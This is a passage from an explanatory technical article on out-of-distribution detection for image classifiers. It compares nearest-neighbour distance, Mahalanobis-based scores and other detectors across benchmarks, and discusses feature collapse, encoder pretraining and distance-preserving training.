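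The threshold is set using only ordinary inputs, by computing r_k for many of them and picking the value that 95% fall below. This gives the distance a standard of comparison, since an input above the threshold is farther from its neighbours than 95% of ordinary inputs are.

However, the method would not reject the X-ray, because scaling removes the only unusual feature of its code, its length. After scaling, the distance from (60, 20) to its third neighbour is 0.197, the same as for the picture at (3, 2). Scaling helps a great deal with real networks, but the method still cannot detect an input whose code is unusual only in length.

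The distance to the k-th neighbour also provides an estimate of how densely the training codes are packed around the input. If k of the n training codes lie within a distance r_k, then

estimated density = k / (n · c · r_kᵐ⁻¹)

where m is the length of the code and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because codes of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. Only r_k differs between inputs, so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by estimated density. The densities themselves are hardly usable. In the network that Sun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the code has 512 numbers, so doubling the distance divides the estimate by 2⁵¹¹.

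Sun and colleagues use this link to prove a theorem. Let ε be the share of out-of-distribution inputs, p_in(z) the density of ordinary inputs at the code z, and p_out(z) the density of out-of-distribution inputs there. By Bayes' rule,

P(ordinary | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [ (1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z) ]

If 10% of inputs are out-of-distribution and the densities at a given input are p_in = 0.05 and p_out = 1, that input has a 31% chance of being in-distribution. The best possible detector would reject inputs when this probability is too low. By the theorem, a suitable threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as a threshold on this probability when the densities are estimated from the neighbours.

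Nobody knows p_out in advance, so to get this result Sun and colleagues assume that out-of-distribution inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ordinary inputs have low density, and that none fall elsewhere. This is a natural choice if one knows nothing about the unfamiliar inputs, but where they fall is most of what a user would want to know. The theorem does not cover an unfamiliar input whose code lands in a dense region. It also uses estimated densities without establishing how accurate they are.

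In 2022 experiments with CIFAR-10 as the training data, distance to the k-th neighbour had a lower average FPR95 (29.15%) than its main competitor, the Mahalanobis distance from the input's code to the nearest class mean (37.94%), and softmax confidence (57.67%). Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five test collections, but it accepted 83.5% of the pictures in a collection of scenes, which raised its average.

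The gap was larger on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues used contrastive training, which pulls the codes of a class together and pushes other codes away, and FPR95 was 38.47% for the neighbour method and 63.24% for Mahalanobis distance. These averages again combine very different results. The neighbour method wrongly accepted 15.55% of close-up pictures of textures but 59.15% of pictures of places. For the network trained contrastively on CIFAR-10, FPR95 averaged 11.07% on the five standard collections but was 38.83% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other classes.

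### How the detectors compare now

Recent benchmarks separate **near** inputs, which resemble the training data but belong to other classes, from **far** inputs, which do not resemble it. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares detectors on three networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 uses image filters, while Swin-B and ViT-B are transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over two collections of near inputs and three of far inputs.

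| Network | Inputs | Softmax confidence | k-th neighbour | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | near | 80.2 | 84.3 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50 | far | 60.1 | 46.1 | 24.0 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| Swin-B | near | 75.9 | 79.2 | 67.3 | 62.7 | 91.3 |
| Swin-B | far | 58.8 | 47.9 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 85.1 |
| ViT-B | near | 79.0 | 83.4 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 84.3 |
| ViT-B | far | 56.4 | 56.8 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 64.4 |

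For near inputs, the distance to the k-th neighbour was worse than softmax confidence on all three networks, though it was slightly better by AUROC on the two transformers. Neither method detected many near inputs. For far inputs, the distance was clearly better on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but no better on ViT-B. Kim and Yoon searched only a random 1% of the training codes, which probably did little harm, since Sun and colleagues got almost the same results with 1% as with all of them.

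Mahalanobis distance has therefore overtaken the neighbours since 2022. Mahalanobis++ scales the codes to length 1 before it computes the distance to the nearest class mean. On ResNet-50 this lowered average FPR95 from 83.9% to 45.1%, though on ViT-B it made almost no difference. MahaVar adds a second term. An ordinary input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the class means vary a lot. An unfamiliar input tends to be moderately far from all of them. With d_c as the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c,

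score = −(smallest d_c) + α · (variance of d_c over the classes)

and a low score marks an unfamiliar input. The variance is useless alone, with an average FPR95 of 88.9%, but it improves the combined score. Kim and Yoon chose α, and the settings of the other methods, with the help of validation images that included out-of-distribution ones. Someone who has no such images may get worse results.

SCALE, the best method in the table for ResNet-50, enlarges the activations by a factor that depends on how much of their total lies in the largest ones, then scores the input from the head's output. On Swin-B it accepts most far inputs, so a detector that works well with one type of network can fail almost completely with another.

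The ranking changes again for small networks. On CIFAR-10, the k-th-neighbour method had the highest average AUROC of all the methods Kim and Yoon compared, at 0.918. On CIFAR-100, it reached only 0.784, while MahaVar reached 0.838.

Improving the encoder can help more than improving the score. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested the k-th neighbour on codes from DINOv2, a network trained on a very large image collection without labels. Average FPR95 on four collections was 28.34%, compared with the 54.68% that Sun and colleagues got with an ordinary ResNet-50 on collections from the same four sources. DINOv2's rate was lower on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs (5.67% compared with 59.77%), but higher on textures (28.04% compared with 10.90%). With such an encoder, "unfamiliar" means only that the input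 is unlike the stored ImageNet examples, because DINOv2 may have been trained on many similar pictures.

Even the best encoders do poorly when inputs from outside the known classes are near enough to the training data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. People had accepted these images as members of ImageNet classes, so they are exceptionally hard to reject. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including one based on distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, on eight networks trained or fine-tuned for ImageNet classes. The best result was an FPR95 of 64.4%, from a variant of Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3-7B, a much larger successor of DINOv2. The best FPR95 for ResNet-50 was 80.2%. Methods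 related to Mahalanobis distance performed best on six of the eight networks.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute part of the difficulty to extreme training codes, which lie far from the centre of the data. In the activations they examined, these codes were on average closer to near inputs than to ordinary ones, so an unfamiliar input can have a close neighbour among them. They limit each activation of a stored code to a range around its mean, which lowered the FPR95 of the k-th-neighbour method on iNaturalist by 5.65 percentage points. They count iNaturalist as near, while Kim and Yoon count it as far, so results for "near" inputs from different papers may not be comparable.

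In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) use CLIP codes to measure, rather than judge, how far each collection is from the training data, and sort the collections into near, middle and far. House numbers are middle for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but far for one trained on a reduced version of ImageNet. The 22 scores they tested do not include the plain distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. On convolutional networks, scores from the head's output did best for near inputs, and scores based on the arrangement of the codes became more competitive as inputs got farther from the training data. On fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of a code lies outside the main directions of the training codes.

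A detector with a low FPR95 can also reject more ordinary inputs than unfamiliar ones if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are far from the training data and a detector has an FPR95 of 19.6%, as MahaVar does on ResNet-50. It rejects about 8 of the 10, but also 5% of the 990 ordinary inputs, or about 50, so only about one rejection in seven is correct. If the 10 inputs are unfamiliar but nearer the training data, it rejects about 3 of them and the same 50 ordinary inputs.

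### Combining agreement and closeness

Some methods combine distance with evidence about the label. NNGuide multiplies a score from the head's output by the input's average similarity to its nearest training examples, giving more weight to examples that the network classifies more confidently. Compared with k-th-neighbour distance, this lowered FPR95 from 82.3% to 77.5% on near inputs and from 50.3% to 42.0% on far ones, averaged over the three networks in Kim and Yoon's comparison. But for textures on ResNet-50, it raised FPR95 from 14.9% to 25.6%.

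Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, builds agreement and closeness into the confidence itself. The method trains a small extra layer and a new linear head on top of a fixed network, and searches for neighbours among the extra layer's codes. It then computes three quantities for each input:

- **Similarity**, q, counts training examples outwards from the nearest one. It stops at the first example that the model misclassifies or that has a different label from the new prediction.
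- **Distance**, d, compares the distance to the nearest training example with the same distance for calibration examples. It is the share of calibration examples that are farther from their nearest training example than the input is. Schmaltz computes this share for each true class and takes the lowest.
- **Magnitude**, z_c, is the head's score for class c.

The confidence in class i is then

(2 + q)^(d · z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d · z_c)

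Setting q = e − 2 and d = 1 turns this into the ordinary softmax. A larger q concentrates confidence on the highest-scoring class, and a smaller d spreads it more evenly. If d is 0, every exponent is 0 and all the classes get the same confidence.

In the small example, we can use the original codes and head and invent plausible values for d:

| Code | q | d | Lead of "dog" | Softmax confidence | Confidence with q and d |
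|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| (5.5, 2.5) | 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| (60, 20) | 3 | 0 | 39.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The X-ray has three neighbours that agree and a very large lead, but it is much farther from its nearest training example than any calibration image is, so the confidence in its classification falls to 50%.

This protection is complete only when d is exactly 0. If the X-ray had a d of 0.1, meaning that at least 10% of the calibration pictures in each class were even farther from their neighbours, its confidence would be 0.998, because the large lead would outweigh the small d. A few badly isolated calibration examples in every class could therefore weaken the protection. Taking the lowest share over the classes reduces this risk, because d becomes 0 once the distance exceeds the largest distance in at least one class. However, an ordinary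 member of a widely scattered class can also get a d of 0.

Schmaltz's method adjusts this confidence for the number of comparable calibration examples before treating it as a probability, and looks for a region in which predictions are reliable. The goal is for predictions with an estimated probability of at least, say, 95% to be right at least 95% of the time, both for each predicted class and for each true class. The method gives no reliable probability to inputs outside the region and leaves them for a person or another procedure. In Schmaltz's experiments, existing methods did not reliably reach this goal even when the data changed only modestly, while the new estimates were much more robust.

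### Does distance predict errors or only novelty?

A classifier can still label an unfamiliar input correctly. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025) tested how often this happens with radar images of ten kinds of target. They trained 50 networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added. They then applied the method of Sun and colleagues with k = 1 and a threshold that flags about 1% of images like those used in training. The table gives the range over the four networks they examined in detail.

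| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects and similar items | 100% | no correct class |
| Random noise | 100% | no correct class |

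The networks classified the simulated images without noise more accurately than the real images from similar angles, even though the simulated images were flagged as outliers more often. Training on noisy images probably made the predicted labels less sensitive to noise, but its absence still changed the codes enough for the images to be flagged. On the real images from a higher angle, the network with the most outliers was also the most accurate, though this set had only 114 images.

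Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. This is convincing for comparisons between collections, but within the real images from similar angles, distance carried some information about errors. All four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on the flagged images. For the most accurate network, the flagged images made up 32% of the set and accounted for 56% of the errors. Rejecting them all would have discarded 336 correct predictions to avoid 96 wrong ones.

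Whether novelty implies an error depends on how the input differs from the training data. If the input belongs to none of the network's classes, as with the photographs in the radar experiment or the letters shown to a digit classifier, every possible prediction is wrong, so detecting the novelty also detects the error. If the input shows a familiar object under new conditions, the prediction may be right. A rotated 4 is still a 4, so the low credibility of predictions on Papernot and McDaniel's rotated digits is a reason to check those predictions but does not show that they are wrong.

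The benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier adds to the evidence that softmax confidence is hard to beat for detecting errors on ordinary inputs. Simple scores based on the class probabilities detected these errors best for both types of network, and the scores that did best on inputs far from the training data were seldom the best at detecting them.

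## Why can an unfamiliar input land among familiar examples?

The X-ray of a hand was unusual because its code, (60, 20), lay far from every dog and cat. Training a classifier does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs get codes far from those of the training examples. If the X-ray's code had been (5.5, 2.5), it would have landed among the dogs. A picture of a dog with that code would have the same neighbours at the same distances, for any distance measure and any k, because the search uses only the input's code.

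A network that separates dogs from cats has to encode something that differs between them, such as the shape of the muzzle. Both animals have fur, so the network need not encode whether a picture shows it. An X-ray of a hand shows no fur, but if the network does not encode fur, this difference will not appear in the latent space.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, derive the effect in a simple linear model. They write each input as

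x = y·a + s

Here y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, a is the direction in which the classes differ, and s is everything else in the input, unrelated to the label. The code is h = Ax, and training adjusts the matrix A while penalising large entries in it. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best A can leave that part out. If δ is a change perpendicular to a, then

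A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ = Ax

The code stays the same however large the change is.

Real networks are nonlinear and usually keep some information that the labels do not require. Test accuracy does not measure how much they keep. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two networks that perform equally well on a toy problem, but only one gives strongly overlapping codes to different inputs.

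Researchers call this overlap **feature collapse**. Neural collapse concerns only the training examples, whereas feature collapse also depends on where unfamiliar inputs go.

If two inputs have the same code at one layer, their codes also match at every later layer, because the later layers receive nothing else. An earlier layer may still separate inputs that the last one does not. People can also deliberately alter inputs to give them misleading support, and *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) found that credibility does not reliably flag such inputs.

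### Dogs encoded as cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small ResNet to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' codes lay almost entirely on top of the cats' in a plot of the two directions in which the codes varied most. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

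The network had learned enough to tell cats from vehicles, and dogs share most of the features that distinguish cats from trucks. Softmax confidence does not solve this problem, because the linear head also receives only the latent code. In a second experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

A network can separate three classes without learning much about animals, so Li and colleagues then used four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist, from a collection of textures, and from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from a larger version of ImageNet that show none of the 1,000 classes.

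For each network and collection, Li and colleagues trained a linear detector on the codes of both ordinary and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. Detectors in real use can't be trained this way, because nobody can supply examples of every unfamiliar input in advance. Even with this advantage, the linear detector made errors, especially on the harder collections. The researchers call these errors irreducible, meaning that no method based on the codes could avoid them.

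They also found that much of the information in the codes hinders detection of unfamiliar images. They computed the main directions of variation in the ordinary and unfamiliar codes together, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images, and the choice did not transfer to other kinds of unfamiliar images. With one transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist.

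Larger networks reduced both problems slowly. Even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest of the 12 networks that Li and colleagues compared, the linear detector had an error (1 minus its AUROC) of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

### Is the remaining error really irreducible?

Another detector can succeed on the same codes where a linear detector fails. Suppose each code is a single number, with half of the ordinary codes at −1, half at 1, and all unfamiliar codes at 0. A linear detector can only rank codes from low to high or from high to low. Either way, it places half of the ordinary codes on each side of the unfamiliar ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. The distance to the nearest ordinary code separates the two groups perfectly, because it is 0 for new ordinary inputs and 1 for unfamiliar ones.

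A linear detector is much more powerful when codes have hundreds of numbers, and this one was also trained on the unfamiliar images. It outperformed the best of six standard methods on all 12 networks. Its remaining error is therefore a reasonable estimate of how hard the task is, though it doesn't prove that no method can do better. None of the six methods used distances to individual neighbours.

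Removing directions also helps with Mahalanobis distance, and the gain may be smaller for neighbours. Like whitening, Mahalanobis distance can amplify noise, and a result from Li and colleagues suggests this matters. Using a ResNet-50, they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that is equal in all directions, which brings the score close to Euclidean distance from the class means. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step, even though the new covariance described the ordinary codes less accurately.

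### Networks trained on one kind of image

Euclidean distance has the opposite weakness, because the directions with the most variation dominate it. This matters most when all the training images come from one **domain**, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite photographs. Tissue slides share a characteristic staining and texture, so these properties don't help to tell one type of tissue from another. The network can discard them, although they would distinguish a slide from a satellite photograph.

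Yang and colleagues studied eight such collections, including tissue, satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses. In six, the codes varied appreciably in only about as many directions as there were classes, even though each code had 2,048 numbers. The codes for rocks and household waste varied in many more directions, because images within those classes are very diverse.

To explain the effect on neighbours, Yang and colleagues split each squared Euclidean distance by Pythagoras' theorem:

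‖h − h′‖² = (distance along the class directions)² + (distance in all other directions)²

If ordinary and unfamiliar codes are both close to zero in the second part, only the class directions can separate them. Yang and colleagues prove that when the two groups are also similar along those directions, their distances to the k-th neighbour have nearly the same distribution.

The theorem assumes that unfamiliar codes have only small components in the other directions, but Yang and colleagues found that these components were larger for unfamiliar codes than for ordinary ones in 38 of 40 trained networks. The codes therefore retain some faint evidence of unfamiliarity, which Mahalanobis distance can amplify. This may be why Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest-neighbour distance on images from other domains.

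Their remedy, **teacher-guided training**, uses DINOv2 as a teacher:

1. Compute DINOv2's code for each training image.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means, leaving mostly information about style, texture and how the image was made.
3. Train the classifier to predict the labels and, through an extra layer, to predict what remains of DINOv2's code.
4. Discard DINOv2 and the extra layer after training.

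The table shows the results averaged over the eight collections. Yang and colleagues reverse the usual definition of FPR95. They set the threshold to detect 95% of the unfamiliar images and report the share of ordinary images wrongly rejected, so a lower FPR95 is still better.

| Network | Score | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | k-th neighbour | 34.98% | 70.28% |
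| ResNet-50 with teacher | k-th neighbour | 22.71% | 68.39% |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher | Mahalanobis | 13.94% | 59.07% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 22.30% | 68.30% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | Mahalanobis | 1.09% | 81.21% |

Using the teacher considerably improved the nearest-neighbour method on other domains, but hardly at all on new classes. Accuracy on the ordinary task stayed about the same or improved on most datasets, but fell by 4.1 percentage points on yoga poses.

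The effect of training is clearest in the last two rows. Before fine-tuning, DINOv2 codes separated other domains almost perfectly, with an error of 1.09%. After fine-tuning on the single-domain labels, the error rose to 22.30%. Yang and colleagues also observed that the codes varied in fewer directions as fine-tuning went on. A network can therefore lose information about unfamiliar inputs while learning to classify familiar ones.

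### Do compact codes help or harm?

If collapse is the problem, pulling each class into a tight cluster might make it worse. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each code towards the centre of its class. Average AUROC was 0.9366 with the penalty and 0.9483 without it. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used only one training run with the penalty and one without, and results with the penalty varied by about 0.0085 over five runs. The scores also came from a small network that combined Mahalanobis distance with two other measures and had been trained on some unfamiliar images.

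*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) likewise argues that the compression associated with neural collapse helps classification but leaves networks unable to recognise that some very simple inputs are unfamiliar.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and divided each network into two parts. A penalty kept the first part's codes spread out, while fixed weights in the second part pushed its codes towards collapse. For one network, VGG17, a detector using the collapsed codes wrongly accepted 65.10% of unfamiliar images, compared with 87.62% for the spread-out codes. The spread-out codes were much better for learning new classes, with an error of 41.85% against 66.36%.

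The results disagree partly because the scores and training data differ. Harun and colleagues calculated their scores from a classifier's outputs, so their result does not show that distances to neighbours improve. A network has to encode a wide range of properties to separate 100 varied ImageNet classes, and some of these properties will also distinguish unfamiliar objects. It needs to encode far fewer to separate tissue types.

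A more basic reason is that compactness describes only the ordinary codes. Suppose they lie within 1.0 of their class centre and an unfamiliar code lies 0.5 from it, so it looks ordinary. If training pulls the ordinary codes to within 0.1 and leaves the unfamiliar one where it is, the unfamiliar code becomes easy to detect. If the same training also moves the unfamiliar code to 0.05, the ordinary codes are just as compact, but the unfamiliar one cannot be detected by its distance from the centre.

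The figures from Harun and colleagues also suggest that compactness is only part of the explanation. A VGG17 trained without their changes had more compact codes than the spread-out part of their network, but it accepted more unfamiliar images (94.92% compared with 87.62%).

Contrastive training also makes classes more compact, and its results are similarly mixed. It worked well with the k-th-neighbour method on ImageNet, but in the single-domain experiments it raised the method's error on other domains from 34.98% to 44.39%.

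### Broader pretraining and a second encoder

An obvious remedy is to use codes from a network that has learned to distinguish many more things. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested large pretrained networks without changing their weights. Codes from DINOv3-L gave an AUROC of 0.943 with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. This was close to the performance of networks fine-tuned for the task, although the detector used no class labels.

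Barkley and colleagues compared two very different detectors on 59 combinations of network and task. One was a form of Mahalanobis distance that treats all the ordinary codes as a single group, and the other was a small generative model that measures how typical a code is of its surroundings. With weaker networks, which detector did better depended on the data. As the networks improved, both detectors improved and the gap between them nearly disappeared, so the encoder mattered more than the choice of score.

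As with DINOv2, such results may overstate how well pretraining prepares a network for things it has never seen, because DINOv3 has very probably seen many cats and trucks. Li and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they compared 54 networks. Those first trained on the larger version of ImageNet, from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come, detected ImageNet-OOD much better than others with almost the same accuracy on ordinary images. Pretraining may give no such benefit in detecting a rare disease or a new type of machine part.

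One can also leave the classifier alone and use a second encoder only to check the input. Judging by its results, unchanged DINOv2 would almost always detect a satellite photograph given to a tissue classifier. It is worse than the classifier's own codes at detecting a new type of tissue, because it gives all tissue slides similar codes. Using both encoders would catch the satellite photograph but leave the problem of new tissue types largely unsolved, since the classifier's own codes also had an error of about 70% there.

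Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier has the same limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more than they resemble cups.

### Training that preserves input distances

Another approach tries to prevent overlap while the network is learning. Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced a method called DUQ in 2020, and Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP in the same year. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), a simpler successor, credits the DUQ paper with identifying feature collapse. These methods encourage the codes to satisfy

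L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where d is a distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. As *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later and fuller account of SNGP, explains, the lower limit stops the network from giving distinct inputs the same code. The upper limit stops a small change in the input from moving the code too far.

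SNGP relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. A technique called spectral normalisation limits how strongly the correction can respond to changes. If the correction changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs, and c is below 1, then

‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − x′‖

The block cannot merge the two inputs, but the guaranteed minimum distance between them shrinks with every block. With c = 0.5 and 16 blocks, that minimum is only 1/65,536 of the original distance.

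In practice there is often no guarantee, because researchers usually let c exceed 1. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that they do this because it works better. The paper proves the weaker result that, under mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs, so fine detail can still disappear. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) proposes a design that controls both limits for the whole network.

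Choosing the input distance d is a more serious difficulty. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance is hard to find for high-dimensional data, and that spectral normalisation amounts to using Euclidean distance. A network that preserved Euclidean distances between photographs would bring back the pixel-by-pixel comparison that latent codes were meant to avoid.

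*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the two-sided limits reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. However, forcing a digit classifier trained on ordinary digits to encode colour made it perform worse on coloured ones, because it could then respond to colour, which has nothing to do with which digit an image shows.

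*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) drops the limits. It argues that a small upper constant concentrates the codes around their mean and so increases collapse. This is not convincing for nearest neighbours, because shrinking every code by the same factor makes the constant smaller without changing which examples are nearest. Which examples are nearest depends on whether the network shrinks some differences much more than others.

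### When should a classifier ignore a change?

No two photographs are identical, so a classifier has to ignore some differences or every new photograph would count as unfamiliar. Designers train networks on shifted and recoloured copies of the same picture so that these changes don't alter the prediction. If a photograph of a dog in fog gets nearly the same latent code as one taken in sunshine, the nearby photographs of dogs may be the right support for the prediction.

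Li and colleagues make this argument themselves. They prefer a classifier that handles scans from a different hospital correctly to one that only flags them as different, and they show that the two aims can conflict. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images and to give uncertain predictions for a large set of unrelated images. The network became better at detecting most collections of new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes fell by more than 10% under changed conditions, such as noise or a different source of photographs.

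Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a varied collection of sentence pairs, on pairs from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. Softmax confidence failed to flag 95.6% of the SNLI pairs. Li and colleagues correctly count this as a failure to detect a different source. But both collections use the same three labels, so accepting an SNLI pair is a mistake in practice only if the model then labels it wrongly.

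A detector fitted to the training data can also confuse new conditions with new classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies changes in weather or lighting that affect familiar and unfamiliar objects together. The AUROC of such detectors fell to around 0.5, which is chance level. If fog shifts the codes of both dogs and foxes, their distance from the sunny training photographs depends more on the fog than on which animal is shown.

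Familiar neighbours are therefore good support only if the change that the network ignored would not alter the correct label, and the code alone doesn't show whether it would. Images of a dog in fog and a fox in sunshine could both get codes among those of the dogs, but the neighbours would support the correct label only for the dog.

It is also risky to assume that a change has no effect because the code still looks ordinary. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions from photographs without ink marks, then tested whether 40 detectors noticed photographs with ink. Most were better at detecting red ink, which resembles the lesions, than green, purple or black ink. Across two collections of skin photographs, ink colours unlike the lesions lowered AUROC by an average of 7.1 percentage points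 for methods based on hidden codes and 1.5 for methods based mainly on the output.

On pictures of metal nuts, the k-th-neighbour method had an AUROC of 0.71 for ink similar in colour to the nuts and 0.37 for ink of other colours. A value below 0.5 means the method tended to score marked nuts as more ordinary than unmarked ones, though there were only 16 marked pictures in total.

To check that the classifier's task was responsible, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and added small squares to the test images. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the distance detected dark squares better.

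The ink that detectors missed still reduced classification accuracy, by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour tended to move the codes in directions where ordinary codes already vary a lot. A mark can therefore move a photograph's code from one familiar region towards another, where its neighbours are close and support the wrong diagnosis.
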